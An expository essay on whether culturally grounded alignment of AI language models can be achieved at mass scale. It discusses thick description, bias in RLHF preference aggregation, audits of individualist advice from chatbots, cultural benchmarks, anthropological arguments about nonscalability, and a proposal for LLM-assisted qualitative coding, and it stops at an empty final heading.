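# Whether culturally grounded alignment of AI can be delivered at mass scale

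## Cultural understanding, appropriate behaviour and what scale means

Cultural alignment means making an AI system's behaviour fit the norms, values and shared meanings of the people it serves. It became a practical matter once a few companies offered the same language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer text) to users in almost every country. People ask these systems about marriage, illness, money and work, and a good answer depends partly on where the person lives and who they live among. Researchers disagree about whether one system can answer well for thousands of communities, or whether such questions need somebody who knows the community.

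An anthropologist at the University of Puget Sound described one such exchange in The Jakarta Post in April 2026. A friend in Indonesia had asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a difficult family dispute. The reply, in faultless Indonesian, advised him to put his own preferences first, communicate directly and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries. The friend felt that something was wrong with this advice, since Indonesian social life tends to give more weight to consensus and to the family as a group. The story is second-hand and has no transcript, and some family disputes do call for distance. It is still a useful example because a spelling checker or a fact checker would have passed the answer.

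### Culture and thick description

Researchers in natural language processing long worked without an agreed definition of culture. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025) reviewed 127 publications and adopted a working definition of culture as the ideas, language and social practices that people in a society develop through interaction. This includes knowledge, which people gain from schooling or experience, such as the fact that tofu pudding is usually sweet in southern China and salty in the north. It includes values, which are the goals people consider desirable, in some order of importance, and norms, which are rules of conduct such as obeying one's parents. Culture also includes shared meanings, which are what a word or an act conveys to people who grew up with it. A chatbot could state many correct facts about Indonesia without being able to explain what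 it means there when a son stops visiting.

*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells a standard anthropological illustration of this last point. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out that the same rapid contraction of one eyelid may be a twitch, a wink, or a parody of somebody else's wink. A thin description records only the movement, while a thick description adds what it meant to the people involved. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz applied the idea to the Balinese cockfight. In a thin account, men bet on two birds with metal spurs, which fight until one dies. Some owners stake a large part of a year's income at even odds on a bird that is visibly the weaker, which looks foolish as a gamble. Geertz's thick account explains that the bets declare alliances and save face, and that the money is secondary. Those who hold that cultural understanding cannot be mass-produced give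 great weight to the fact that anthropologists usually spend one to three years in a place before they write such an account.

A thin record of the Indonesian exchange would include only a man, a quarrel and a request for advice, while a thick one would add who in the family is senior to whom, who stands to lose face, and how others would interpret an absence from the next family gathering. The chatbot's answer contained what may be called a thick error, a fault of connotation, coherence, specificity or missing context that a local reader notices even though the stated facts may be right.

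### Understanding and appropriate behaviour

The term "cultural competence" often covers two different achievements. Culturally appropriate behaviour is output that members of a community judge fitting in its context, however it was produced. Cultural understanding is the ability to grasp what an act or phrase means to members of a community, including in new cases.

A system can behave appropriately without cultural understanding. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of test questions for six Asia-Pacific places. Each question pairs a short text with a picture, and one pairs "Should I gift this?" with a clock. Answering yes is safe, because giving a clock harms nobody, but it is inappropriate in Chinese-speaking settings, where the phrase for giving a clock sounds almost the same as the phrase for attending a funeral. A system could get this right with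 a stored rule against clocks. Raters who look at a single answer cannot tell whether the system followed such a rule or understood the pun. The difference would show only with a new gift whose name also sounded like a misfortune.

A model can behave appropriately without understanding a culture by relying on memory or by being cautious. The chatbot in the Indonesian case could have asked who else was involved in the dispute and whether an older relative might mediate, which takes far less insight than knowing the answer. *CultureConverse* (2026), a system for simulating conversations in East and Southeast Asia, includes an example of a model that did not ask. A simulated user in Malaysian Borneo, who has little time or money, wants to return a neighbour's hospitality. The neighbour had brought tuak, an alcoholic drink, and the model recommends tuak as the default gift in return, although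 some guests in the village may be Muslim. The exchange scored 5 for honesty and 1 for harmlessness. A local reader might judge it less harshly because the neighbour had brought tuak first, but one question about the guests would have avoided the fault.

Models can also fail in the opposite way, by having the knowledge and not using it. The anthropologist who reported the Indonesian exchange asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about *malu*, which dictionaries translate as "shame" but anthropologists describe as closer to a shared awareness of one's place among others. A person might feel it after speaking out of turn in front of elders. When asked to define the word, the models included its social side. But when given a scenario in which somebody simply felt *malu*, all three treated it as a private emotion, and one typical answer recommended self-reflection and confidence-building. Liu and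 colleagues describe the same problem in research that asks models directly about norms, where the replies do not always match how the model behaves in conversation. A quiz on Indonesian customs would therefore have been a poor guide to the advice the friend received.

Even if an AI system does not understand anything, it may still behave appropriately, so a high score on a test of behaviour does not establish understanding.

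### Scale and oversight

"Scale" has at least three senses in this debate, and success in one of them says little about the others.

The easiest kind of scale to achieve is more users. A model that answers one person in Indonesia can answer a million others there at small extra cost, but its faults will reach them too.

Serving more communities is harder. Lora Aroyo, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that most current models handle some 70 to 100 languages and most benchmarks test 10 to 20, while the world has about 7,000 (reported by 심, 2026, for the Korean outlet Newspim). The number of languages understates the task, because people who share a language and a country disagree. Parrish and colleagues had local raters judge the same answers and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement exceeded 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore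 but was between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. India, for example, may therefore have no single standard of appropriate behaviour for a system to learn.

Scale can also mean covering more kinds of situation, which is the sense people most easily overlook. A model may give correct advice on gift etiquette but go wrong on an inheritance, a funeral or a quarrel between brothers. Test sets seldom cover such situations. Most questions in *Pluralis* follow a template that begins "Should I", and the paper warns that this may hide failures that appear when people write indirectly or mix languages.

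Two kinds of people who know a culture can guard against such failures. Insiders have lived in the community and can judge from experience. Domain experts, such as anthropologists, linguists and clinicians, have trained knowledge of a culture or a field, and may also be insiders. What either group can achieve depends on when they become involved.

Design-time oversight is expert work before release, such as choosing training material or writing tests. Regional experts did this when they wrote the *Pluralis* questions from local law, religion and custom. Such work benefits every later user but covers only the situations that somebody foresaw. In audit oversight, people examine samples of output after release. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) estimate that roughly 10 per cent of the items in the safety datasets they studied are culturally sensitive, meaning that raters would probably pass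 them as safe if the relevant cultures were missing from the panel. They also found that language models can help pick out such items for human review, so reviewers can find more of them in a small sample. Developers can use an audit to correct the next version of a system, but it comes too late for people who have already acted on the system's advice.

Run-time oversight means that a person checks individual answers as users receive them. An Indonesian family counsellor who read the chatbot's reply before the friend did could have stopped it. This is the closest equivalent to a human adviser's care, and the only form of oversight in which the work grows with every question asked. AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* describes AI as operating "at speeds and scales beyond human oversight". That is true of reading every answer but much less obviously true of checking a sample, so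 a claim that culture needs human oversight means little unless it specifies which kind.

### How cultural assumptions enter a model

Developers make a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, they repeatedly adjust the model's numerical parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of a text across an enormous collection. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no settled way of answering questions. Developers then take further steps to make it behave according to some human values. These steps have come to be called alignment, though *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023) remarks that different parties use the term for different things.

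One culture can first outweigh others in the training text. English made up about 89.7 per cent of the training text of Llama 2, an older model from Meta, and Arabic accounts for under 1 per cent of large training collections, according to the article in The Jakarta Post. The big commercial developers publish no comparable figures. The kind of text also matters. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, suggests that the English-language writing from which a model learns to give advice, such as self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts, is heavily individualist. An essay from the National University of Singapore (NUS) argues that cultural alignment depends on implicit understandings that the data never contained. If so, more data of the same sort would not supply them.

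The later adjustment also adds assumptions. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developer uses these choices, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores.

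Suppose 100 people compare two replies to the Indonesian question, and 70 prefer "set boundaries" while 30 prefer "ask an elder to mediate". The formula then puts the first reply ahead by the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. That number reflects the size of the majority but not who was in the minority. If the 30 were the Indonesians in the group, training would still push the model away from their answer, even for Indonesian users. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes this objection in the Malaysian context, arguing that a varied group of raters can still produce a reward model with one outlook because a single score hides their disagreement. It also cites 2024 research finding that the pull towards English-speaking cultural contexts could grow after this kind of training.

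In practice, the raters may not be varied to begin with. Peter and Devlin (2025) argue in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that current techniques mostly reflect the preferences of a narrow reference group. Developers may also specify values directly. Jeripity Venkata thinks Claude's leaning may come partly from the principles Anthropic used to train it, which he reads as favouring individual autonomy. He presents these explanations as plausible but did not test them against each other, which is hard for outsiders to do while developers keep their training data private.

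### The pattern in models of 2026

Jeripity Venkata proposed these explanations for the results of his audit, the most detailed recent measurement of the tendency that the Indonesian friend noticed. He wrote ten personal dilemmas, each ending in "What should I do?". In one, an eldest child has a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. In another, a newly married woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career. He put the dilemmas to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries, not including Indonesia. For nine countries, he used three versions of each dilemma: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence naming the user's country, and in English with that sentence. For the United States, he used only English, without naming the country. He collected 840 answers in total.

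Two other language models acted as judges, scoring each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for the country's own attitudes, derived from the World Values Survey of 2017 to 2022. A positive gap means the advice was more individualist than the survey answers would predict.

| | Mean gap |
|---|---|
| All answers | +0.76 |
| Nigeria | +1.85 |
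| India | +0.82 |
| Japan | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.46 |

Only for Japan did the models err in the other direction, advising users as if they lived in a more traditional and group-minded society than the survey shows. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to old stereotypes in English-language writing. The gap also varied widely by subject, and could change direction between family matters and work. It was +1.85 for the married woman's career and about +1.8 for an arranged marriage, but −0.26 for a worker who thinks the manager is wrong, where the models advised more deference than the survey would suggest.

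The figures for individual countries are less reliable than the overall direction. Jeripity Venkata reports the largest gaps for Nigeria and India, but the averages in his appendix imply larger gaps for Russia (about +1.2), China (about +1.2) and Brazil (about +0.9) than for India. They also imply a gap of about +0.65 for the United States. The models' advice was therefore more individualist than Americans' own survey answers, so "Western values" is an imprecise name for what the models express.

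The survey scores look doubtful. Japan scores exactly 5.00 on both divorce and religion, and a national average can reach the end of a scale only if practically every respondent gives the extreme answer. Those two items are the standard for four of the ten dilemmas. The advice to Japanese users scored between 3.5 and 3.9, on the individualist side of the midpoint, so the reversal depends entirely on the survey score. For India the advice averaged about 3.0, which is balanced on the judges' scale.

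Without the survey, the remaining finding is that answers outside the United States averaged between 3.7 and 3.9, depending on the version, on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Even this is uncertain, because the dilemmas went through Google Translate and the answers were rated by machine judges that may share the leaning they measure, rather than by people from any of the ten countries.

The problem also appears across languages. In the talk that 심 reported, on 6 October 2026, Aroyo gave results for the same questions about Singaporean culture in three of the country's official languages. About 60 per cent of the answers were appropriate when the question was in English, about 50 per cent in Malay and about 40 per cent in Tamil. 심 names neither the models nor the dataset. The figures probably come from *Pluralis*, which Aroyo co-authored and which covers the same places and Singaporean languages,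 though its published numbers differ.

The published scores are less consistent than the talk suggests. Parrish and colleagues tested three open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, and used a machine judge to score them from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). One model's score worsened from 0.17 in English to 0.27 in Malay and 0.46 in Tamil, much as Aroyo described. Another did better in Tamil, at 0.21, than in English, at 0.33. These scores have wide margins of error.

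Part of the drop may also come from language errors that have little to do with culture. An automated check in the same project found 20.4 per cent of the Malay and Tamil answers for Singapore badly ungrammatical, compared with 0.7 per cent of the English ones. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes replies to Malay questions that drifted into Indonesian, English or Japanese. A reader may well call such an answer inappropriate when the problem is only the model's poor command of the language.

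Models do not always score higher in English. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test across 14 languages, accuracy was 36.4 per cent on English translations of the questions, about 8 points lower than on the native-language originals. The *Pluralis* questions were translated in the other direction, from English into Malay and Tamil. One possible explanation for both results is that a question loses some of its context when translated in either direction, but neither project tested this directly.

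English also varies within Singapore. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) compared several dialects and found that language models lost the most accuracy on colloquial Singaporean English, whose grammar differs most from standard English. Singaporeans who type the way they talk may therefore get worse results than the 60 per cent.

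## The case that cultural understanding cannot be mass-produced

A model that stumbles over colloquial Singaporean English would probably improve if its developers gave it more of that English to learn from. Some anthropologists and technology researchers hold that culture poses a different sort of problem, which more data would not solve. No single work states their whole argument, but its parts fit together like this:

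1. What an act or a phrase means depends on the local context.
2. People who know that context hold much of their knowledge tacitly, meaning that they can use it but have trouble putting it into words.
3. Methods that work at large scale need standard categories.
4. Standard categories discard the context.
5. Whatever such methods spread to millions of users is therefore something other than cultural understanding.

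The support for these steps is uneven. It includes a position paper without experiments, a set of workshops, a history of sugar plantations and a critical reading of existing tests. Only the workshops had people from the cultures concerned judge a model's output.

### Meaning depends on local context

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), researchers at NUS, make the fullest recent case for the importance of context in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*. They compare culture to a fractal, a shape that shows as much detail under magnification as from a distance. Family life in one country may look like a single subject, but under close study it divides by region, class and generation. A developer who tries to align a model with every aspect of culture at once is therefore trying to capture infinite complexity, and gathering more data does not bring the developer any closer to finishing.

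On this view, most developers collect items such as "Singaporeans value being on time", the location of a famous statue, or survey answers on whether men make better executives than women, and train or test a model on them. They do this without first defining what a culturally good answer would be, so whatever pattern the model extracts from uneven data becomes the definition.

The proposed remedy comes from social science, where researchers usually study a bounded context and leave the culture as a whole alone. *Taming Cultural Fractals*, an earlier essay by the same three researchers, gives Indonesian business culture and Vietnamese family dynamics as examples of targets that a developer could define clearly. The 2025 paper then sets three conditions, all of which the researchers consider necessary for cultural alignment:

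- The model contains a representation of a cultural context with clear limits, which follow from the intended use.
- It can produce "thick outputs", a term adapted from Geertz's thick description. These are answers that convey layers of meaning, such as formality, hierarchy and respect, as well as correct facts.
- It anchors each answer in the prompt, so that the answer reflects the context and intent that the user has stated or implied.

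The *malu* test described earlier shows why anchoring matters, because the chatbots could define the word but did not apply its social side to the person in the scenario.

Orlowski and colleagues conclude from the need for anchoring that cultural alignment exists only in individual interactions and is not a general property of a model. The same advice may suit one user and offend another, and users decide what it means. A model that scored 90 per cent on a set of cultural questions might still lack cultural depth.

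This conclusion goes too far. Two of the paper's own conditions, the representation and the capacity for thick outputs, describe the model. Doctors also treat one patient at a time, and it still makes sense to say that one doctor is better with children than another. If one model gave fitting replies to 80 of 100 Indonesian questions about family quarrels and another to 40, that would be a real difference between the models, at least for questions of that kind. The paper makes a better case for the more modest claim that a score means little until somebody says which users and situations it covers.

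A small experiment also fits the modest version better. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, gave 72 two-choice survey questions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, and told it to answer as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. In one version the model gave only the number of its choice. In another it reasoned first, and in a third it wrote something longer, such as an editorial or a contribution to a radio show. They then scored its answers on how closely they matched those of real survey respondents.

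Having the model reason before it answered raised the score by 0.05 for three of the countries and by 0.08 for China, but the margins of error overlapped. India scored lowest and China second lowest in all three versions, so something about the model evidently stayed the same when the form of the interaction changed. The longer texts were closer to ordinary writing, but more of them had to be left out of the measurement. Between 29 and 40 per cent, depending on the country, did not clearly support either answer, while fewer than 2 per cent of the bare choices were unusable.

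The fractal comparison also has limits. A coastline shows more detail the closer one looks, but sailors still manage with charts. Orlowski and colleagues similarly compare an AI system's picture of culture to a flat map of the globe, which is useful even though it always distorts. Some meanings also hold over a wide area; for example, the rule against giving clocks as gifts applies across Chinese-speaking settings.

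Scoping still leaves developers to decide where to stop. If each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages needed only ten bounded contexts, such as family, illness and work, developers would have to define 70,000 of them, and closer study would divide each one further.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

People understand their own culture intuitively and struggle to explain it systematically. Orlowski and colleagues ask how a machine that learns from writing that leaves out most of the context could pick up what people cannot state themselves. The most detailed evidence on this point comes from workshops in South Asia that dealt with pictures instead of text.

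For *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), Qadri, Díaz and colleagues worked with 37 people, 11 in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Local research partners recruited them, taking into account the social divisions that mattered in each country. Each participant wrote prompts that combined an identity with a place or event they knew, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. The researchers ran these prompts through an image generator and sent each participant the results to comment on alone. They deliberately did not define a "good" representation. Participants then met for about four hours, in person in Pakistan and Sri Lanka and online in India, to compare their judgements and try more prompts.

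The researchers sorted the complaints into five categories.

| Fault | What it means | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | An object that has one true form looks wrong | Sri Lankans could not get a correct picture of the Lotus Tower, the country's tallest structure |
| Missingness | Things that give a place its character are absent | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, had no beaches |
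| Specificity | The details belong to some other group or region | A Pakistani participant thought the long dresses and hijabs looked more Arab |
| Coherence | The elements do not belong together, or people behave as nobody there would | One Sri Lankan picture combined Tamil clothes with lanterns that looked Chinese |
| Connotation | The details are possible but suggest something false or unwelcome | Every man in a set of Pakistani pictures had a beard |

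Anybody with a photograph of the Lotus Tower could spot an incorrect image of it. The other faults are thick errors, and finding them takes some knowledge of how people live. One picture showed women wearing jewellery at the Press Club, which is physically possible, but a Pakistani participant objected because women go there to protest and these looked as if they had come for a picnic.

The categories also fit the advice that the Indonesian friend received. The advice left out any older relative who might mediate, which resembles missingness. Its talk of cutting people off probably sounded colder in an Indonesian family than it would in an American one, which is a matter of connotation. Qadri and colleagues leave open how their method should change for text.

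Participants sometimes knew that a picture was wrong but could not say why. When asked for reasons, four of them gave answers such as "there's a vibe" or "there's an energy". Participants also doubted that foreigners could judge the pictures, since an outsider might mistake a stereotype for an accurate picture. One Pakistani participant admitted having the same weakness with Africa.

People who lived in a country did not know all of its customs either. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant said that people in Skardu celebrate the festival of Nauroz for ten days and hold contests in which the person whose egg breaks loses. Another was used to music and sports at Nauroz. A third had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. A developer whose only Pakistani adviser came from one of those two cities might never learn that a picture of Nauroz needed checking.

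Other disagreements were about what pictures of Pakistan are for, and no expert could have settled them by knowing more about the country. One Pakistani participant thought pictures of the country's women should show the traditional dress most of them wear, while another wanted at least one picture in four to show a modern woman. A third said ambassadors would want the best possible images of Pakistan, whereas the people in the room wanted stray cats and electricity poles.

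Tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than the remarks about a vibe suggest. Once participants saw a faulty picture, they explained enough to fill five categories. A Sri Lankan participant expected everyone to look at the next set with a keener eye after the discussion, so some of the knowledge evidently passed between them in an afternoon. Children learn most of their manners from example and correction, without written rules. Raters who cannot explain a preference can still record it, and developers already train models on such choices.

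This kind of teaching would still need raters from the right community and mistakes for them to react to. The Sri Lankan participants noticed the missing beaches because they had seen a series of pictures without any. Rare situations produce few examples, so a reviewer may never see the funeral or inheritance dispute in which the model's advice would do the most harm.

### Scaling and standard categories

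The idea that growth requires sameness comes from the anthropologist Anna Tsing, who developed it in work on plantations and wild mushrooms. *On Nonscalability* (Tsing, 2012) defines scalability as the ability to expand without distorting the framework. In her later book, *The Mushroom at the End of the World*, a business is scalable if it can grow without changing how it is organised, and a research project is scalable if it admits only data that already fit its framework. Something is nonscalable if it cannot expand in this way, usually because each new relationship may change it.

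Her main example of a scalable project is the sugar plantation that Portuguese planters developed in Brazil in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The planters killed the local people and cleared the local plants. They grew cane from cuttings, so every plant was a clone, and the cane had few relations with other species there. They brought enslaved people from Africa to do the work. These workers had no local ties and so no established escape routes. The mill set everyone's pace of work. Land, cane and workers had become interchangeable, and planters could repeat the arrangement across the world's warm regions.

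Tsing contrasts the cane with matsutake, a mushroom that takes carbohydrates from the roots of certain trees and helps those trees survive in poor soil. By the time she wrote the book, Japanese research institutes had spent millions of yen trying without success to farm matsutake.

She concludes that scalability removes meaningful diversity, the kind that might change things. A plantation could have workers from many places as long as their differences never affected how it ran. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that gave the same advice in a hundred languages would lack meaningful diversity, because the choice of language would not change the advice.

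In *Against Scale*, Hanna and Park (2020) apply Tsing's idea to the technology industry. They use "scale thinking" to mean an outlook in which scalability is morally good, growth must be measurable, and designers achieve it by reducing a system to a few elements they can count and manipulate. Such a system needs interchangeable units of work and users who are alike, or who differ only within limits fixed in advance.

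People outside those limits tend to fare badly. Hanna and Park cite the case, first told by the media scholar Safiya Noble, of a hair salon with mainly Black customers in an American college town. The owner felt the review site Yelp was telling people she did not exist, and she had to go to great lengths to get listed. Her customers hesitated to use the feature that recorded their visits because they already felt too many people were watching them. The feature worked for most businesses, but it depended on customers being willing to announce where they were.

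As an alternative, Hanna and Park describe Bed-Stuy Strong, a network of neighbours in Brooklyn who distributed food and money during the Covid-19 pandemic. Someone who gave money one week might receive help the next. The network's volunteer programmers chose not to build for rapid growth. They wanted tools that would help volunteers see who was elderly, had a weak immune system, lived with children or needed help urgently, and adjust what they did.

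The example is awkward for the argument, since "elderly" and "lives with children" are standard categories too. At Bed-Stuy Strong, unlike in a standardised system, a neighbour started with the category and then found out the rest. Categories and context can evidently coexist when somebody fills in the detail. Hanna and Park wrote about technology in general and did not consider whether a language model could fill in that detail. Defenders of language models begin their reply with this possibility.

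In *The Mushroom at the End of the World*, Tsing herself warns against treating scalable projects as bad and nonscalable ones as good. She points out that unregulated loggers destroy forests faster than scientific foresters do. Her argument is therefore no reason to assume that a local expert's advice is better merely because it can't be mass-produced. A village elder, for example, may know exactly what a gesture means and still give a young woman terrible advice.

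The book also describes large businesses that depend on nonscalable work. Walmart requires suppliers to put barcodes on their goods, so it can track and sell them in bulk regardless of how each supplier makes them. Tsing presents this as a warning, because the arrangement lets Walmart ignore working conditions. But it also shows that not every part of a large operation has to be standardized. An AI company could conceivably sell one assistant worldwide while small groups in many places supplied the cultural knowledge in their own ways, though it might ignore those groups' working conditions too.

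Kostakis, Lemos and Kouvara (2024), in *Another Scalability is Possible!*, dispute the link between growth and sameness more directly. They describe farmers' networks in France, the United States and Greece that publish free designs for small agricultural tools. A workshop in the mountains of north-western Greece, in which two of the paper's three authors are involved, adapts these designs to local farms and shares the results. The paper calls this "scaling wide", and the workshop's work shows that a common design can change as it spreads.

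The farm tools are only a partial answer to Tsing's argument, because somebody who knew the local farms had to adapt them in every new place. Kostakis and colleagues also acknowledge that volunteers burn out and that most contributors to open hardware are white men from Europe and North America. Their model helps local knowledge spread further, but it still needs people in each place to do the work.

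### What tests of culture leave out

Standard categories rule out cultural understanding only if they discard context that matters. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for this loss of context in 20 benchmarks, the test sets researchers use to compare models. They found that a benchmark may treat culture as knowledge to recall, preferences to match, something people do in particular situations, or a source of stereotypes to avoid. Most of the prominent benchmarks concentrate on knowledge and preferences, which are easier to score.

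They identify six faults in benchmarks and trace them all to the field's drive for scalability and numbers. Some benchmarks take their material from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, whose users are mostly Western, urban and male. Some equate a country with a culture, and one puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Others let a few raters stand for a whole group, reduce moral judgement to survey answers, assume a consensus where people disagree, or remove context from the situations in their questions.

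The paper's tally supports a weaker claim than step 4 of the argument. It covers 21 benchmarks, although the text gives the number as 20, and marks 20 of them as biased towards certain websites and 16 as relying too much on a few raters. Using other sources and raters could reduce both problems. The tally marks only six benchmarks as equating countries with cultures and four as lacking context. Even these numbers are unreliable, because the researchers criticise BBQ and CASA in the text for missing context but do not mark them for it in the tally. They chose their examples by hand and do not claim that they are representative.

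They also cite large projects that keep more of the context. BLEnD tests everyday knowledge in 16 regions and 13 languages with material that draws on local communities, and more than 400 people contributed to the Southeast Asian project SEACrowd. Standard categories often discard context, but how much depends on who designs them and how much effort goes into the design.

That effort can be considerable. The South Asian discussions alone took about 150 hours of participants' time, if all 37 stayed for the full four hours, and they covered one type of output in three countries. Qadri and colleagues concede that thick evaluation requires time and investment, which limits how far it can scale or generalise. They do not claim that their findings hold elsewhere, and they leave open how developers should use such results to improve a model.

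The researchers propose keeping simple tests and using both thin and thick description. Some anthropologists have defended thin description as a starting point and a way of seeing broad patterns. Simple tests would check plain facts such as landmarks, while discussions with local people would assess coherence and connotation. The researchers present this division of labour as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

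### Whether an expert must attend each conversation

These researchers call for better-defined aims, more qualitative evaluation and a larger role for people who know the culture. None of them shows that every culturally delicate conversation needs an expert.

The practical steps in *Taming Cultural Fractals* could serve a great many users. Researchers would gather material through interviews and focus groups, and trained raters would reward thick answers during reinforcement learning. Templates would add unstated context to the prompt, and the system's memory would carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. AlKhamissi and colleagues likewise want social scientists to help lead every stage of a project, from defining the problem to evaluating the result, and expect language technology to help spread the social scientists' findings. These are forms of design-time and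 audit oversight.

Each answer may succeed or fail in its own context, but that alone does not mean a person must read every answer at run time. Somebody would also have to show that a model cannot take in enough of the context by itself, even with good training and the chance to ask questions. An experiment could test this by having members of the community judge conversations with and without supervision by a knowledgeable person, without knowing which were supervised. None of the researchers discussed here ran such an experiment.

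Even if cultural understanding does not scale, this could matter less than it seems, because many users only need the AI to behave appropriately, for example by asking about the guests, as in the Malaysian example.

### Partial understanding in people

Human professionals also work with partial understanding. Doctors, teachers and family counsellors in any large city advise people whose customs they know only from outside, and few of their clients would prefer no adviser. Even anthropologists who spend years in one place do not claim to know everything about it. Orlowski and colleagues accept this. They want AI systems to navigate social contexts "comparably to humans", and in their earlier essay they suggest average human competence as the benchmark.

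The case against mass production is much weaker if AI is held to the same standard as people, though two differences between people and current systems remain. One is that people often notice when they don't know enough. The participant who had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi said so, whereas the chatbot in the Indonesian case gave its advice with no sign of doubt. This difference may not last, because developers may be able to train models to hesitate and ask.

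The other difference is the number of advisers. Suppose a thousand counsellors each misjudge one client in ten. Because their blind spots differ, a client who gets bad advice from one can try another. A single model with the same error rate might misjudge the same tenth of its users every time, and asking again would bring much the same advice. Those users would probably include many whom Hanna and Park describe as outside the limits of the design, and an average score would not reveal them.

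Developers who adopt a human standard must also decide which human to use. A well-read foreigner may know about Nauroz from an encyclopaedia, while a lifelong resident of Lahore may never have come across it. A grandmother in Skardu would be better than either at judging whether a picture of the festival looked right. A current model might already match the foreigner, but matching the grandmother would take far more help from people in Skardu.

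## The case that language models can interpret culture at scale

The volunteers at Bed-Stuy Strong could get to know each neighbour's circumstances, but a national health service would need far too many listeners to do the same for every patient. In the position paper *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) argue that language models could supply some of the missing capacity. They accept much of the case against mass production but reject the idea that thick description can only be done on a small scale. Because thick descriptions consist of words, language models can now do at least part of the writing and interpreting that until recently only people could do.

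### What institutions can perceive

The argument builds on the idea of legibility from the political scientist James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*. A state can't ask all its citizens what they want, because the answers would vary too much to be usable, so it applies standard measures to the whole population. These measures make some facts usable and leave others out. Kommers and colleagues extend this idea to any large arrangement of people and machines, such as a hospital network or a social media platform. Something is legible to such a system if the system can record and process it. A music-streaming service, for example, records which songs a listener skips but not whether the listener is working or entertaining friends.

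Hospitals have the same difficulty. The World Health Organization defines health as physical, mental and social well-being, but hospitals measure their work by length of stay, readmissions and deaths. The researchers consider these figures important but doubt that a better one would close the gap, because they expect any number that stands in for a richer aim to fail eventually. An institution with enough anthropologists, historians and literary critics could represent meaning well, and the researchers propose that language models do part of that job alongside human experts.

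The paper contains no experiment. It acknowledges that its plan depends on whether models can write thick descriptions close to human quality and whether an institution can act on them without losing the complexity again.

### From a text to a score

Kommers and colleagues' most concrete suggestion extends qualitative coding, a standard way for social scientists to turn texts into numbers. A researcher writes a code, which defines a feature to look for and a scale for scoring it. In the paper's example, the code describes how people's punctuation changes when they are enraged, and coders score each social media post from 0 (not present) to 3 (highly present). An expert normally writes a new code for every study, and trained assistants can then apply it. Under the proposal, a language model would do both, while professional coders score some of the same texts as a check.

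In a hypothetical example, a hospital in Indonesia asks its patients for a rating and a comment. One patient gives four stars out of five and writes, "The doctor was kind and explained everything. My eldest brother arrived at six, after I had signed."

1. The model writes a thick description of the comment. The patient may be complaining, politely, that the staff obtained consent before the person who speaks for the family had heard the explanation.
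2. From this and similar comments the model drafts a code called "family left out of a decision". A 0 means no sign of it, 1 a possible hint, 2 a clear sign and 3 the main point of the comment.
3. The model applies the code to all 10,000 comments from that year and gives this one a 2.
4. Human coders score 200 of the comments without seeing the model's scores. Where the scores differ, they reread the comment and revise the code if necessary.

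The hospital could then find out which wards leave families out most often, which neither the stars nor the readmission rate would tell it.

Kommers and colleagues name five challenges for any scheme of this kind, and the patient's two sentences raise all of them:

- Meaning depends on context, which a list of attributes such as country, language and ethnicity does not supply. Knowing that the patient is Indonesian would not settle whether this particular brother has a say.
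- Several readings may be legitimate. The patient may only have been recording when a visitor came. If one coder gives the comment a 3 and another gives it a 0, the average of 1.5 matches neither reading, so the system should keep both. The researchers cite early work in which models could tell innocent uses of a phrase from coded political ones.
- Interpretation needs both lived experience and critical distance. Geertz called the terms in which people describe their own lives experience-near, and an analyst's terms experience-distant. A gambler talks about a slot machine, while an AI researcher describes the same thing as an "n-armed bandit". "Family left out of a decision" is likewise an analyst's phrase that the patient might never use.
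- What something means is a separate matter from how much it means. A score of 2 records how clearly the comment shows the feature, but the patient may have been mildly annoyed or deeply hurt. The paper treats the link between the two as an open problem.
- Meanings change. Families may come to expect something different from doctors, partly because of what hospitals measure, and this year's code could misread comments written five years from now.

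The distinction between experience-near and experience-distant concepts also helps to explain the *malu* test. The chatbots could give an experience-distant account of the word, but they needed the experience-near concept to advise somebody who felt *malu*.

The comparison with human coders is the main safeguard, but it can miss errors about small groups, a weakness the paper does not discuss. If 3 per cent of the hospital's patients belong to one minority, a random sample of 200 comments will contain about six of theirs. The model could misread every comment from that group and still agree well with the coders overall. The procedure also reduces the comments to a number, so managers who see only that 14 per cent of comments scored 2 or higher are back to a thin description, unless they can easily look up what the patients wrote.

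### From institutions to chatbots

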